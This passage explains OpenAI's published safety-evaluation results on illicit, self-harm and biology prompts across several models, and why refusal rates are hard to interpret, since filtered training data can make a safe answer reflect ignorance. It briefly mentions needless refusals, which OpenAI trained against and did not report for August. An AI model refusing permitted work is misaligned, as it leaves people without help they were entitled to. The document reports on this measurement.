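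The illicit categories are the closest substitute for chemical synthesis requests, and results on them show no consistent relationship with results on self-harm. On OpenAI's harder prompts, o1 did better than GPT-4o on illicit requests and worse on self-harm instructions. GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5.1 in both areas, and GPT-5.5 was worse than GPT-5.4 in both. Even a consistent pattern would not have shown that training on one subject affected the other, because so many other things changed between these models.

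OpenAI does publish separate results for biology. In the August update, GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe answers to 95.4% of the most dangerous biology prompts, up from 94.3% for the July version, and to 94.5% of dual-use prompts, up from 91.1%. OpenAI describes the two versions as on par. It had added training data on both needless refusals and failures to refuse for the GPT-5.6 family, but the August results don't show how often the model refuses needlessly.

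A chemistry series would also have to distinguish refusal from lack of knowledge. OpenAI filtered GPT-4.5's pretraining data to remove a small, targeted set of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The material removed had little or no legitimate use. A model that never saw certain instructions may give a safe answer because it does not know them. OpenAI also said its tests for made-up information did not cover chemistry, so a model's apparent help with a chemical question could be wrong, as could its safety advice.
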